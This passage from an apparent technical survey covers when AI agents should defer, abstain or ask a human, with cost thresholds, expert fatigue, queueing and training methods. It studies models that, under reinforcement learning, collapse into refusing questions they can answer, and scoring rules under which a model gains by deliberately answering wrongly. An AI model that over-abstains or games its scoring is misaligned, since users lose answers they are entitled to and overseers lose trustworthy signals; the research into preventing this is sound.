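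Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives one for a small "junior" language model that can hand a task to a stronger "senior" model at any point in its work. The junior model has finished t of T steps and believes with probability b that its final answer will be right. Each further step costs κ, handing over costs γ, a wrong final answer costs L, and the senior model is right with probability q. The expected costs from here on are:

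- γ + (1 − q)L for handing over;
- (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L for finishing the task.

Handing over is cheaper when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

The first two terms are the fixed-price threshold for a fallible responder. The third allows for the cost of the remaining steps, which the junior model saves by stopping. With Shaikh's example values (q = 0.9, γ = 0.15, κ = 0.002 and T = 40), the model should hand over when its belief is below these levels:

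| Steps finished | A wrong answer costs 1 | A wrong answer costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.828 | 0.893 |
| 20 | 0.790 | 0.889 |
| 40 | 0.750 | 0.885 |

A tenfold increase in the loss raises the final threshold from 0.75 to 0.885 at the same price. The final threshold never exceeds 0.9, however large the loss, because a junior model with confidence above 0.9 is more reliable than the senior one.

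The formula compares handing over now with never handing over, and leaves out the option of working a little longer before deciding. In Shaikh's simulation, the junior model succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks, so it usually starts well below 0.828. Under the formula, it handed over 62 per cent of tasks after a single step, and 93.4 per cent of answers were right at an average cost of 0.129 for computation and handovers. A rule that allowed for later evidence got 96.0 per cent right at a cost of 0.111. It handed over only 40 per cent of tasks, since another step cost 0.002 and often showed whether the junior model was on course.

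Shaikh also proves that, at the thresholds in the table, inaccurate beliefs add a cost of at most L times their average error. If beliefs are off by 0.05 on average, the added cost is at most 0.05 when a wrong answer costs 1. When a wrong answer costs 10, the limit rises to 0.5, more than three times the price of a handover. Accurate confidence estimates therefore matter more when stakes are high. When Shaikh made 30 per cent of the failing cases look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. The handover rate also fell, from 47 to 37 per cent, because the junior model no longer handed those cases over.

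Shaikh recommends estimating the belief separately from the costs. If the loss or the price changes, the designer only has to recalculate the thresholds, whereas a policy trained directly on one set of costs needs retraining. In a first test with two real coding models, which used a constant threshold, handing over partway through an answer did better than deciding whether to hand over after a complete answer, at the same cost.

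### What happens as the cost of a miss rises

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will exceed 18°C, which can harm salmon. The system either acts on the prediction or sends the day to an expert. In the main scenario, a review costs 1, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100. With a perfect expert, the system should send a day classified as safe for review if the chance of error is above 1 per cent, and a day classified as warm if it is above 33 per cent.

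Yu and colleagues then varied the cost of a miss from 1 to 500. The share of days reviewed rose from 1.7 per cent and levelled off at 44.0 per cent. It probably levelled off because a miss can happen only on a day that the classifier predicts is safe. About 45 per cent of the test days were safe, so once the system reviews nearly all the days with that prediction, raising the cost further does not increase the share. When a miss cost 5, reviewing cost slightly more than relying on the classifier (0.275 a day against 0.268). Reviewing cost 19 per cent less when a miss cost 10, and 78 per cent less when a miss cost 100.

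High stakes also set the threshold at a low level of risk, where there is little data. To apply the 1 per cent threshold, the system had to distinguish a 0.5 per cent risk from a 2 per cent risk with only 1,195 days of training data. Its estimator combined six kinds of signal and ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's confidence did. Yet a simple confidence rule cost 0.416 a day, compared with 0.567 for the estimator, and reviewed only 31 per cent of days.

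These figures assume an expert who is always right. An expert who is right with probability a also makes mistakes that become more expensive with the stakes, so the expected cost of a review is

1 + (1 − a)(100p + 3(1 − p)),

where p is the chance that the day is warm. With a = 0.7, the threshold for reviewing a day that the classifier calls safe rises from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. On a day with a 2 per cent chance of being warm, relying on the classifier costs 2.0 on average. A perfect review costs 1, and a review by this expert costs about 2.5.

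Reviews improve accuracy only if the expert is right more often than the classifier on the days reviewed, which here means more than 93.05 per cent of the time. Simulated reviewers who were right 90 per cent of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7 to 91.3 per cent, while those right 95 per cent of the time raised it to 93.6. When reviewers were right 70 per cent of the time, a system that assumed they were perfect had a cost of 1.99 a day. Giving the system the true figure lowered the cost to 1.56 and the share of days reviewed from 44.0 to 36.8 per cent, but accuracy was still only 84 per cent.

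Yu and colleagues handle unfamiliar rivers by changing the risk estimate rather than the price. If a day's measurements lie outside the range of the training data, the system treats the chance of error as at least one half. At ten other river stations, where the classifier was wrong on 34 to 83 per cent of days, this rule sent every day to the expert. With perfect reviewers, it was the lowest-cost policy at eight of those stations. The rule is a safe fallback, but it doesn't help the system choose which of those days most need a review.

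### When one catastrophe is final

Thresholds of this kind minimise an average, which makes sense only if good results can make up for bad ones. If an assistant makes 1,000 decisions, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding an irreparable disaster, the chance of avoiding one throughout is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, even though the average decision looks excellent.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply payoffs instead of adding them. In each round the agent receives an input and either acts or queries a mentor, who acts in its place. A query is thus a deferral, although the agent also learns what the mentor chose. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe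 altogether. The agent never sees these probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's product of payoffs minus its own.

Queries have no price in this model. The aim is an algorithm whose regret falls to zero and which queries in a shrinking share of rounds as the number of rounds T grows. Plaut and colleagues first show that this is impossible in general. They divide the possible inputs into many small regions, each with its own right action, so a query in one region gives no information about the others. If there are far more regions than queries, the agent must keep guessing, and in the worst case its regret approaches 1 even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

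The positive result needs further assumptions. One is local generalisation, which means that if the mentor's action was safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar input, and the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between them. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in one place. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as the mentor.

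The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It queries the mentor at random in a small share of rounds to keep the weights accurate. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and checks whether the mentor has ever chosen the action that policy proposes for a similar input. It takes the action if so and queries the mentor if not. The random queries and the weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

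If n numbers describe each input, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of rounds with a query as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the query share halves when T grows 64-fold if n = 1, but only when T grows more than four-trillion-fold if n = 10. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent may need far fewer queries, but when n is large they are little help in predicting how soon supervision can decline.

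The measure of similarity also has to account for danger. Two folders may have almost the same name, size and date while only one contains the contract. An assistant that compares folders by those features would apply the mentor's "delete" for one folder to the other, so local generalisation would fail in a case where the assistant needs it.

An agent with work to do must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that are never reset and whose actions permanently change their situation. Such an agent might face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and be unable to tell which is which without help. The paper proves that, with a mentor and similar assumptions, the agent's average reward per step approaches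 the mentor's while its rate of queries falls to zero.

In a system that adds rewards, a designer can account for a disaster that would end the assistant's work by making the loss large enough, without changing the price of a question. If 500 tasks worth 1 each would be left undone, the loss is 500 plus the direct damage.

### Charging for the user's effort

Questions with the same stakes can take the human different amounts of work to answer. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* describes a method called PPP, which prices a question by how hard it is to answer. The agent receives a vague version of a detailed task description, and a language model plays the user, who has the full text. A low-effort question is one that the full text answers. A medium-effort question goes beyond the text, so the simulated user thinks about it and then declines to answer. A high-effort question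 would require the user to do more work, such as inspecting the code.

The agent loses 0.1 for a medium-effort question and 0.5 for a high-effort one, and it gets the 0.05 bonus only if all its questions are low-effort. A further term adapts the penalty to the simulated user. Some users dislike questions, and the agent loses 1 for asking them anything, which cancels the reward for solving the task. Others want at least three questions, and the agent loses 1 for each one missing.

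It is unclear whether an agent that asks nothing earns the bonus. Read literally, the condition holds for a silent agent, since it asked no question that took more than low effort. However, the appendix says the bonus is meant to encourage necessary clarifying questions, and adding it raised the average number of questions from 0.81 to 1.10 per task. Silence therefore probably doesn't earn the bonus, but anyone reusing the formula should state the rule.

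Training then limits the total reward to the range from 0 to 1, which changes the prices in practice. Leaving aside the terms for user preferences, the rewards are:

| Result | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, low-effort questions only | 1.05 | 1 |
| Solved, one high-effort question | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failed, low-effort questions only | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failed, one high-effort question | −0.5 | 0 |
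| Failed, five high-effort questions | −2.5 | 0 |

An agent that solves the task completely gets no bonus, so it earns 1 whether it asks no questions or only easy ones. If it fails, the first high-effort question lowers its reward by at most the bonus, and further ones don't lower it at all. An agent that expects to fail without help therefore has little reason to avoid high-effort questions.

On finding the functions to change in a software project, training with the effort term raised the task score of a model with 36 billion parameters from 38.6 to 56.3. It also raised the share of sessions that demanded only low effort from the user from 43.7 to 75.6 per cent. Training without the term still raised the task score to 53.4, but the share of low-effort sessions fell to 37.8 per cent. With the effort term, the agent learned to ask in all the sessions with vague instructions, up from half,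 and seldom asked when the instructions were precise. Medium-effort questions first became more common during training and then rarer.

The researchers also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the trained agent. In 79 per cent of sessions, participants said that the number of questions was about right, and they rated the agent 3.75 overall on average, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. But the trained agent asked more high-effort questions than the other two, partly because the questions treated as easy in the simulation did not match those that people found easy. A designer who prices effort this way should time some real users answering the questions.

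### Tired experts and growing queues

Answering one question also affects how well and how soon the human can answer the next. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical load is 50. They simulate experts whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines. One starts at 90 per cent, peaks at 100 and eventually falls towards 70.

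Part of this effect needs no change in price, because the confidence threshold below which the agent should ask already depends on the user's accuracy. With a price of 1 for a question and 10 for an error, the threshold was 0.85 for a user who is right 95 per cent of the time. If fatigue cuts that user's accuracy to 80 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.70. But each question also tires the user for later cases, and the price should include that effect. If one more question lowers the user's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on each of the next 20 cases, it adds 20 × 0.002 × 10 = 0.4 to the expected losses.

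Zhang and colleagues give the policy a count of the cases the expert has already handled, so it can save the expert for harder cases later in the session. During training, they also keep the expert's share of cases within a band by raising the price of deferral when the policy defers too often and rewarding deferral when it defers too seldom. To have the system handle about 40 per cent of cases alone, they set the expert's share between 55 and 65 per cent. On image-classification tasks, their method was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of coverage they tested. The experts were simulated and recovered only between sessions, so the results do not cover short breaks within a session.

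A queue raises the price even if the experts never tire. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a language model that either answers a query or sends it to experts who are always right but can fall behind. The system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below

1 − M(b)/L,

where L is the cost of a wrong answer, b is the number of queries already waiting, and M(b) is the marginal cost of deferral. M(b) consists of the cost of the review itself and the expected delay that one more query causes to itself and others.

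In their experiments a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each round of waiting costs 0.03 per query. The experts finish one query in a round with probability 0.35, and the queue holds at most eight. In the last round, when no more queries will arrive, M(b) works out at 0.25 + (0.03/0.35)(b + 0.65):

| Queries already waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if the chance of being right is below |
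|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

When seven queries are waiting, deferral makes sense only for answers that are almost certainly wrong. In earlier rounds, the penalty for deferring one more query also includes the delay to queries that have yet to arrive.

The system also has to learn how reliable the language model is, and it finds out whether an answer was right only if it defers the query and an expert reviews it. If a few early successes make the model look better than it is, the system stops deferring those queries and never corrects its estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises towards the observed rate as reviews come in. This makes the system defer more while it is uncertain, but it doesn't count the uncertainty twice, because an early review also improves later decisions. On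 a set of medical questions, the model's confidence was a poor predictor of its accuracy. A system that used this confidence as its estimate of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of their method.

### Several agents and one human

When several agents work for the same person, a question from one delays the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a case in which each agent has its own task and lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question to the human. While the question is pending, the agent may keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The human is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period.

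One might expect an agent with other work to put off asking, since it has something useful to do. The opposite can be true. Suppose each period of delay costs 1, submitting a question costs 1, an answer costs another 1 and a search costs 0.1. The human is available half the time, and there is a 50 per cent chance that a single search will find the information. The expected total costs are:

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the human is away |
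|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first, because it would otherwise spend that time waiting. If the agent has other work, searching delays that work. If it asks at once and the human is free, it gets the answer while it works. This lowers the total cost, but the probability that the human has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

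In this example, the case for asking early also depends on the agent being able to withdraw the question. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, searching first would be better, at a cost of 3.60. An interface that lets agents withdraw questions can therefore lead them to ask more questions and still save money, so the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses the human's time.

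Wang and colleagues also show that no method of scoring each task separately always gives the best order for the human to answer questions. In their example, task A is urgent, but a search of the records has a 75 per cent chance of finding its answer. Task B is less urgent, and a search has a 10 per cent chance. With only these two tasks, the human should answer A first. If a third task, C, can be resolved only by the human, it is better to answer B first while the search for A runs, because that search will probably succeed and leave the human free for C in the next period.

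Finding the exact best plan becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues estimate the cost of sharing a human from pairs of tasks. They define the pairwise price of shared attention as the lowest expected cost of two tasks that share one human, minus what the two would cost if each had its own. If neither task has other work to do or any chance of a successful search, the price is the lower of the two delay costs multiplied by the average wait for the human. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 per period and the human is available half the time, the average wait is two periods and the price is 1 × 2 = 2. Their policy adds these prices to the costs of the separate tasks and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total.

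On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy cost on average only 0.07 per cent more than the best possible plan. It cost 18 per cent less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29 per cent less than searching once and then asking, and 31 per cent less than asking in random order. Most of that saving came from deciding well when to search, ask or work. Adding the pairwise prices saved only 1.1 per cent on average compared with a policy that made these decisions for each task but ignored the competition for the human, but it saved 12 per cent with 48 tasks.

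Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with language-model agents on purchasing tasks, four at a time, with a scripted human. When the human was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, pairwise prices lowered costs by 11 per cent compared with ignoring the competition. This saving is an average over only ten sets of tasks and varied widely between them, but it is close to the 9 per cent that the model predicts. When the human was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same.

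The model assumes that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess. It also needs an estimate of how often the human is available. When Wang and colleagues set that estimate 20 percentage points too low, the cost was within 1 per cent of the best possible on average, but 10 per cent above it in the worst case. Ignoring the competition for the human's time then worked slightly better than using pairwise prices, because those prices were too high.

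## Preventing collapse into always abstaining or asking

Even with a well-chosen price, training may not find the policy that is best at that price. Che and colleagues found that training a language model on the scoring rule behind Chow's threshold (+1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining) can make it abstain on everything, including questions it almost always gets right. This is a form of collapse, in which training ends in a policy that uses an action almost always or almost never, regardless of the case. The usual safeguard against drastic changes in behaviour doesn't prevent it, and the average reward rises while it happens.

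### How the gate closes

Che and colleagues treat the decision to answer as a gate. For each question the model computes a number v and answers with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

At v = 0 it answers half the time, and at a large negative v it almost always abstains. Two forces act on v during training. The reward gradient pushes v up when answering scores better than abstaining and down when it scores worse. The KL anchor, a penalty that grows as the trained policy moves away from the model it started from, pulls v back towards its starting value v₀. If the model is right with probability q, the total force is

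σ′(v) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)],

where β is the strength of the anchor. The terms before β are the expected score for answering.

The factor σ′(v) is the slope of σ, which equals σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), and it multiplies both forces. It is no surprise that the reward gradient fades, because a model that hardly ever answers hardly ever finds out what an answer would earn. The new observation is that the anchor fades with it. Here are the two forces for a question that the model gets right 95 per cent of the time, with λ = 4.5, β = 0.01 and a model that originally answered 88 per cent of the time:

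| v | Chance of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.076 | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.181 | 0.0050 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 0.0048 | 0.00047 |
| −10 | 0.0045% | 0.000033 | 0.0000054 |

Both forces correctly push towards answering, but by the last row they are too weak to have any effect in a normal training run. The anchor's penalty is also small. At this strength, going from answering 88 per cent of the time to never answering loses a total of 0.02 points, while a single wrong answer loses 4.5.

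An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random, fades in the same way. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would help, because the reversed penalty grows without limit as the answer rate approaches zero. Che and colleagues prove that this keeps the answer rate above a floor proportional to β. But the floor is low, at roughly 0.4 per cent for the model in the table if answers lose 2.4 points on average.

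Some designs have no penalty that keeps the decision to abstain or defer close to the original model's behavior. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a model a special token that stops its reasoning and triggers a refusal or a handover, and using the token earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The original model never produces this token, so the KL penalty is undefined for it, and the method computes the penalty only over the other tokens.

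### Three conditions for collapse

A fading gradient slows training, but something must first close the gate on questions the model can answer. Che and colleagues identify three conditions for this, and removing any one of them prevents collapse in the class of models they analyse.

Answering everything must lose points on average, which happens when the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below Chow's threshold (82 per cent at λ = 4.5). On hard questions, accuracy easily falls below the threshold even at λ = 1. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models had a total above zero.

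Collapse also requires the questions to share a bounded readout. The model decides whether to answer every question from the same internal signal, compressed into a fixed range, plus an offset common to all questions. Losses on hard questions lower the offset, which makes the model less likely to answer easy questions too. If each question had its own v, training would settle at v₀ plus the expected score divided by β. That value is far above zero for an easy question and far below zero for a hard one, so the policy would be close to the best one.

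Finally, abstaining must be an action the model takes during training. An abstention ends the attempt with a score of 0, so it doesn't show whether the answer would have been right.

The average reward rises throughout because abstaining really is better than answering everything. Take a training set in which the model gets 25 per cent right on four fifths of the questions and 95 per cent right on the rest, with λ = 4.5. The average scores are:

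| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Answer a random 1 per cent | −0.02 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.15 |

A model that collapses gets 94 per cent of the possible improvement, and its reward curve looks like one from successful training. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, a result they call the collapse law.

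The collapse isn't permanent, because the model very slowly learns to favour the profitable questions and the average reward eventually becomes positive. A stronger anchor does little to speed this up. In simulation, making the anchor a hundred times stronger reduced the time it took for the average reward to become positive by only about a quarter.

A designer could try to break the first condition by adding easy questions. In the example above, easy questions would have to make up more than 81 per cent of the training set before answering everything gained points. At λ = 1 the figure is 36 per cent, so a mild penalty is much safer in this respect, though it also makes the model answer when it is less confident.

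### How group normalisation changes the penalty

Many language models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this division can erase the designer's penalty.

When seven responses in a group of eight abstain and one answers, a right answer gives rewards of seven zeros and a 1, and its normalised reward is √7, or about 2.6. A wrong answer with a penalty of λ = 4.5 gives seven zeros and a −4.5, and its normalised reward is about −2.6, the same as it would be at λ = 1 or λ = 100. Once answers are rare, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and training favours answering whenever the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

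At λ = 4.5, questions that the model would answer with 50 to 82 per cent accuracy are worth declining. The normalised rewards push the model away from answering these questions while it answers them often, but towards answering them once it rarely does. In Che and colleagues' analysis, if each question has its own v, the two pushes balance at an answer rate of about 1/G, where G is the group size. The group size then determines how often the model answers these questions, and the penalty has little influence.

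Not dividing by the standard deviation restores the intended penalty but doesn't prevent collapse. The common technique of discarding groups in which every response got the same reward, and sampling new ones, doesn't prevent it either. It makes each training step more effective but requires more samples per step, and these two effects cancel exactly.

### Collapse in real language models

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions. On four fifths of the training questions, the model was right 15 to 35 per cent of the time, and on the rest it was right at least 90 per cent of the time. The model's first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the probability of answering exactly. Their training method did not divide by the standard deviation, which rules out group normalisation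 as the cause.

In all three runs, the smaller model's median probability of answering, measured on 500 held-out questions that it could answer, fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When forced to answer, the model was right 94 to 97 per cent of the time throughout training, so it had not lost the ability to answer these questions.

A control run used the same questions and random numbers but removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept their KL penalty. In all three pairs of runs, the control's median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every measurement. This is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a test batch was exactly zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.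 The control's reward gradient at the same step was 108.

The larger model was more cautious from the start, answering only 51 per cent of the questions it could answer when offered the option to abstain. It collapsed by step 10 and answered about one time in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it recovered, and the median probability of answering returned to 1.0. The average reached only 0.65, because the model was still unlikely to answer many of the questions. Its control run rose to 0.93 within the first ten steps. The recovery shows that collapse can be temporary, but it occurred in a single run, and few designers would continue training for thousands of steps in the hope of recovery.

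### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues address this collapse by removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c. Once the model is in use, software withholds answers whose confidence is below Chow's threshold. Because the model has no option to abstain during training, it cannot learn to choose that option every time.

The score for each answer is

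α × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is the Brier score, which favours honest reports. The first part is a reward for correctness, and its weight α has to be above 1.

Without the correctness reward, a model can score higher by giving wrong answers. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 30 per cent confidence scores 0.79 on average, but it would score 1 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. With the correctness reward weighted at α = 2, the honest attempt scores 1.39 and the deliberate failure still scores 1. The confidence signal must also remain active below the threshold. When Che and colleagues switched it off there in simulation, the learned confidence stopped falling at 0.7499, just below the threshold of 0.75.

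They trained the models this way on the same mixture of questions, with α = 2. Coverage here is the share of the easy questions on which the reported confidence was above the threshold.

| | Coverage | Accuracy | Brier error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, start of training | 47% | 43% | 0.27 |
| 1.5B, end of training (three runs) | 78–81% | 69% | 0.22 |
| 7B, end of training (one run) | 98% | 94% | 0.05 |

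The smaller model still withheld about a fifth of the answers it should have given, because its confidence estimates were not accurate enough. A small added component read these estimates from the model's internal state. These runs don't show whether a model that states its confidence in words would do as well. Che and colleagues cite evidence that such statements reflect how committed the model is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct.

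The experiments cover one family of models, short questions that a program can grade, and training mixtures built to meet the first condition. They also forced the choice between answering and refusing into a single token. The theory doesn't fully cover ordinary language models, in which the same parameters produce both answers and refusals, although the collapse occurred in such models.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give separate evidence for keeping the decision to abstain outside the model. They trained three language models purely for accuracy, then used a separate confidence estimator to decide which answers to withhold. They compared this with three methods that train a model to abstain, matching the share of questions answered so that no method could look better simply by answering fewer. With the separate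 estimator, the error rate among the answers given was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with the best of the three methods, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with the other two. But it beat the best method in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also found that abstention training helped mainly because the trained model answered more questions correctly. About 84 per cent of the answers the best method withheld would have been wrong, but a good confidence estimator applied to the untrained model did equally well. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the estimator has to be refitted afterwards. A change in costs needs only a new threshold, as with Shaikh's handover rule.

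For an agent that acts on files, "always answer" means always choosing an action during training, even one that may be harmful. This is acceptable in a simulation or on a copy of the user's files. Training the confidence report also requires a judgment of each action, and when the agent is unsure what the user wants, only a user or a good simulation of one can provide that judgment.

### When training to abstain works

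Several teams have trained models to abstain under similar scoring rules without total collapse. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a method they call Reinforced Hesitation to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They tried penalties (λ) from 0 to 20. At λ = 1, the model solved 77.5 per cent of the test puzzles, abstained on 19.5 per cent and got about 3 per cent wrong, compared with about 15 per cent wrong with no penalty.

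The results fit the first of Che and colleagues' conditions well. The model trained without a penalty was right about 85 per cent of the time, which gives a rough idea of what answering everything would score:

| λ | Score for answering everything at 85% accuracy | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.70 | Abstains selectively |
| 2 | +0.55 | Abstains selectively |
| 5 | +0.10 | Abstains selectively |
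| 10 | −0.65 | Abstention jumps to about 90% near step 80, then falls |
| 20 | −2.15 | Abstains on everything |

At λ = 10, the model's abstention rate on easy puzzles peaked at 97 per cent and then settled at about 10 per cent, while its rate on hard puzzles stayed above 95 per cent. This looks like a faster version of the escape from near-universal abstention at 7B.

The match is not perfect. Early in training the model was much less accurate, and about 40 per cent of its responses ran over the length limit, which counted as an error with an extra penalty. Answering must therefore have lost points at first even under smaller penalties. The models rarely abstained until they had learned to finish their responses properly, so they may have become good at the puzzles before training pushed them into always abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues also used no KL anchor and a version of GRPO that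 doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalties took effect as chosen.

Each penalty produced a separate model, and the models were then used in sequence. If the most cautious model abstains, the puzzle passes to the next most cautious, and so on down to the model trained without a penalty. This solved 88.1 per cent of the puzzles with 2.2 attempts on average, although 11.5 per cent of the answers were still wrong.

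*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known success, and used λ = 1 with GRPO and a KL anchor. On a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents available to the model, wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 per cent. The percentage right minus the percentage wrong rose from 5.3 to 37.2, and the model abstained on 24 per cent of the questions. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while models trained only for accuracy answered nearly all of them wrongly.

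Che and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't contradict their theory. At λ = 1, replacing the penalty with 1 changes nothing. Training data with retrieved documents may be easy enough that answering everything gains points. Where answering everything does lose points, a collapse would also raise the average reward, so a rising average isn't evidence of success.

The second reason fits Wei and colleagues' results with retrieved documents but doesn't explain their results without them. With documents, a version of their model trained to answer everything was right on 60.3 per cent of the questions and wrong on 39.5 per cent, so answering gained points on average. Without documents, a Qwen model trained to answer everything was right on only 35.3 per cent and wrong on 64.5 per cent, so answering lost points on average. Yet the model trained to abstain still answered about a third of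 the questions, and roughly three quarters of those answers were right. This answer rate was measured, so the third reason doesn't apply either. Losing points on average is evidently not enough to cause collapse. Wei and colleagues' models may have avoided it because they refused in free text instead of through a single token, a case that Che and colleagues did not test.

The same rule did cause collapse when Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2026), in *MASH*, applied it at λ = 1 to a 3-billion-parameter model. On all three of their question sets, the model abstained on everything within 25 steps. A model they trained to answer without help was right on 26, 27 and 9 per cent of the questions in the three sets. Their training also marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the reference, which makes a model look less accurate than it is. They note that Wei and colleagues also saw abstention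 on the vast majority of questions with exact matching. A designer should therefore estimate the score for answering everything with the same grader that training will use.

It is also unclear how far the reward can control the abstention rate. Wei and colleagues tried scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, which should raise the confidence needed to answer from 25 to 50 and then 75 per cent. The abstention rate rose from 15.4 to 24.0 and then 33.7 per cent. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained the method with different scores for abstaining, the answer rate barely changed. Group normalisation may partly explain this, because a lone answer in a group of abstentions gets the same normalised reward whichever of these scores the designer picks.

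*TIAR* gives more credit for abstaining on harder questions. If a quarter of the model's attempts at a question are right, abstaining avoids an expected loss of 0.75 and gives up an expected gain of 0.25, for a net value of 0.5. If half are right, the net value is zero, as in the ordinary rule. Abstention is still an action, however, so the gradient can still vanish.

### If the action is a question with a price

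Che and colleagues analysed abstention but not asking. The calculation below extends theirs to an agent that either acts alone or incurs a penalty c to ask a user who is right with probability r. Nobody has tested this extension directly.

If the agent follows the user's answer, asking scores (1 + λ)r − λ − c on average. The force on v, which now controls the chance of acting alone, becomes

σ′(v) × [(1 + λ)(q − r) + c − β(v − v₀)].

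The factor σ′(v) is still there, so both forces again fade as the agent stops acting alone. The first condition changes, so that collapse into constant asking becomes possible when the agent's average accuracy is below r − c/(1 + λ), the break-even threshold for a fixed price.

At λ = 4.5 and a price of 0.5, that threshold is 91 per cent if the user never errs, compared with 82 per cent for abstaining. An agent that is right 85 per cent of the time on average could therefore collapse into always asking but not into always abstaining. If the user is right 80 per cent of the time, the threshold for asking drops to 71 per cent. Collapse into always asking is more likely when users are reliable and the price of asking is low.

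Collapse into always asking would also be harder to notice than collapse into always abstaining. An agent that always abstains has an average reward of zero, which should make a designer suspicious. An agent that always asks a perfect user at a price of 0.5 has an average reward of 0.5 and makes no mistakes. The only sign of trouble is that it asks about folders it could have handled alone.

Group normalisation could also erase the price of asking. If seven of eight attempts ask a perfect user, they score 0.5 each. The eighth acts alone and scores 1 if it is right or −4.5 if it is wrong. Normalisation turns the eighth attempt's score into +2.6 or −2.6, as before, so training favours acting alone whenever confidence is above 50 per cent. This happens at any price above zero, as long as asking always leads to the same score. If some answers lead to mistakes, the scores for asking vary and the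 effect is weaker.

An agent that asks still acts on the answer and sees the result, whereas an agent that abstains learns nothing from the attempt. Asking may therefore make the agent better at the task, which would raise its accuracy when acting alone and help it stop asking every time.

The confidence report could also be used to decide when an agent asks. In training, the agent would first report how likely it is to be right alone, and software would then choose at random whether it has to act alone or ask. The episodes without a question would train the report, and those with one would teach the agent to use answers. After training, software would compare the report with the break-even threshold to decide whether the agent asks. If some errors are worse than others, the agent should predict the expected reward of acting alone instead of a single probability.

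### Models that always search once

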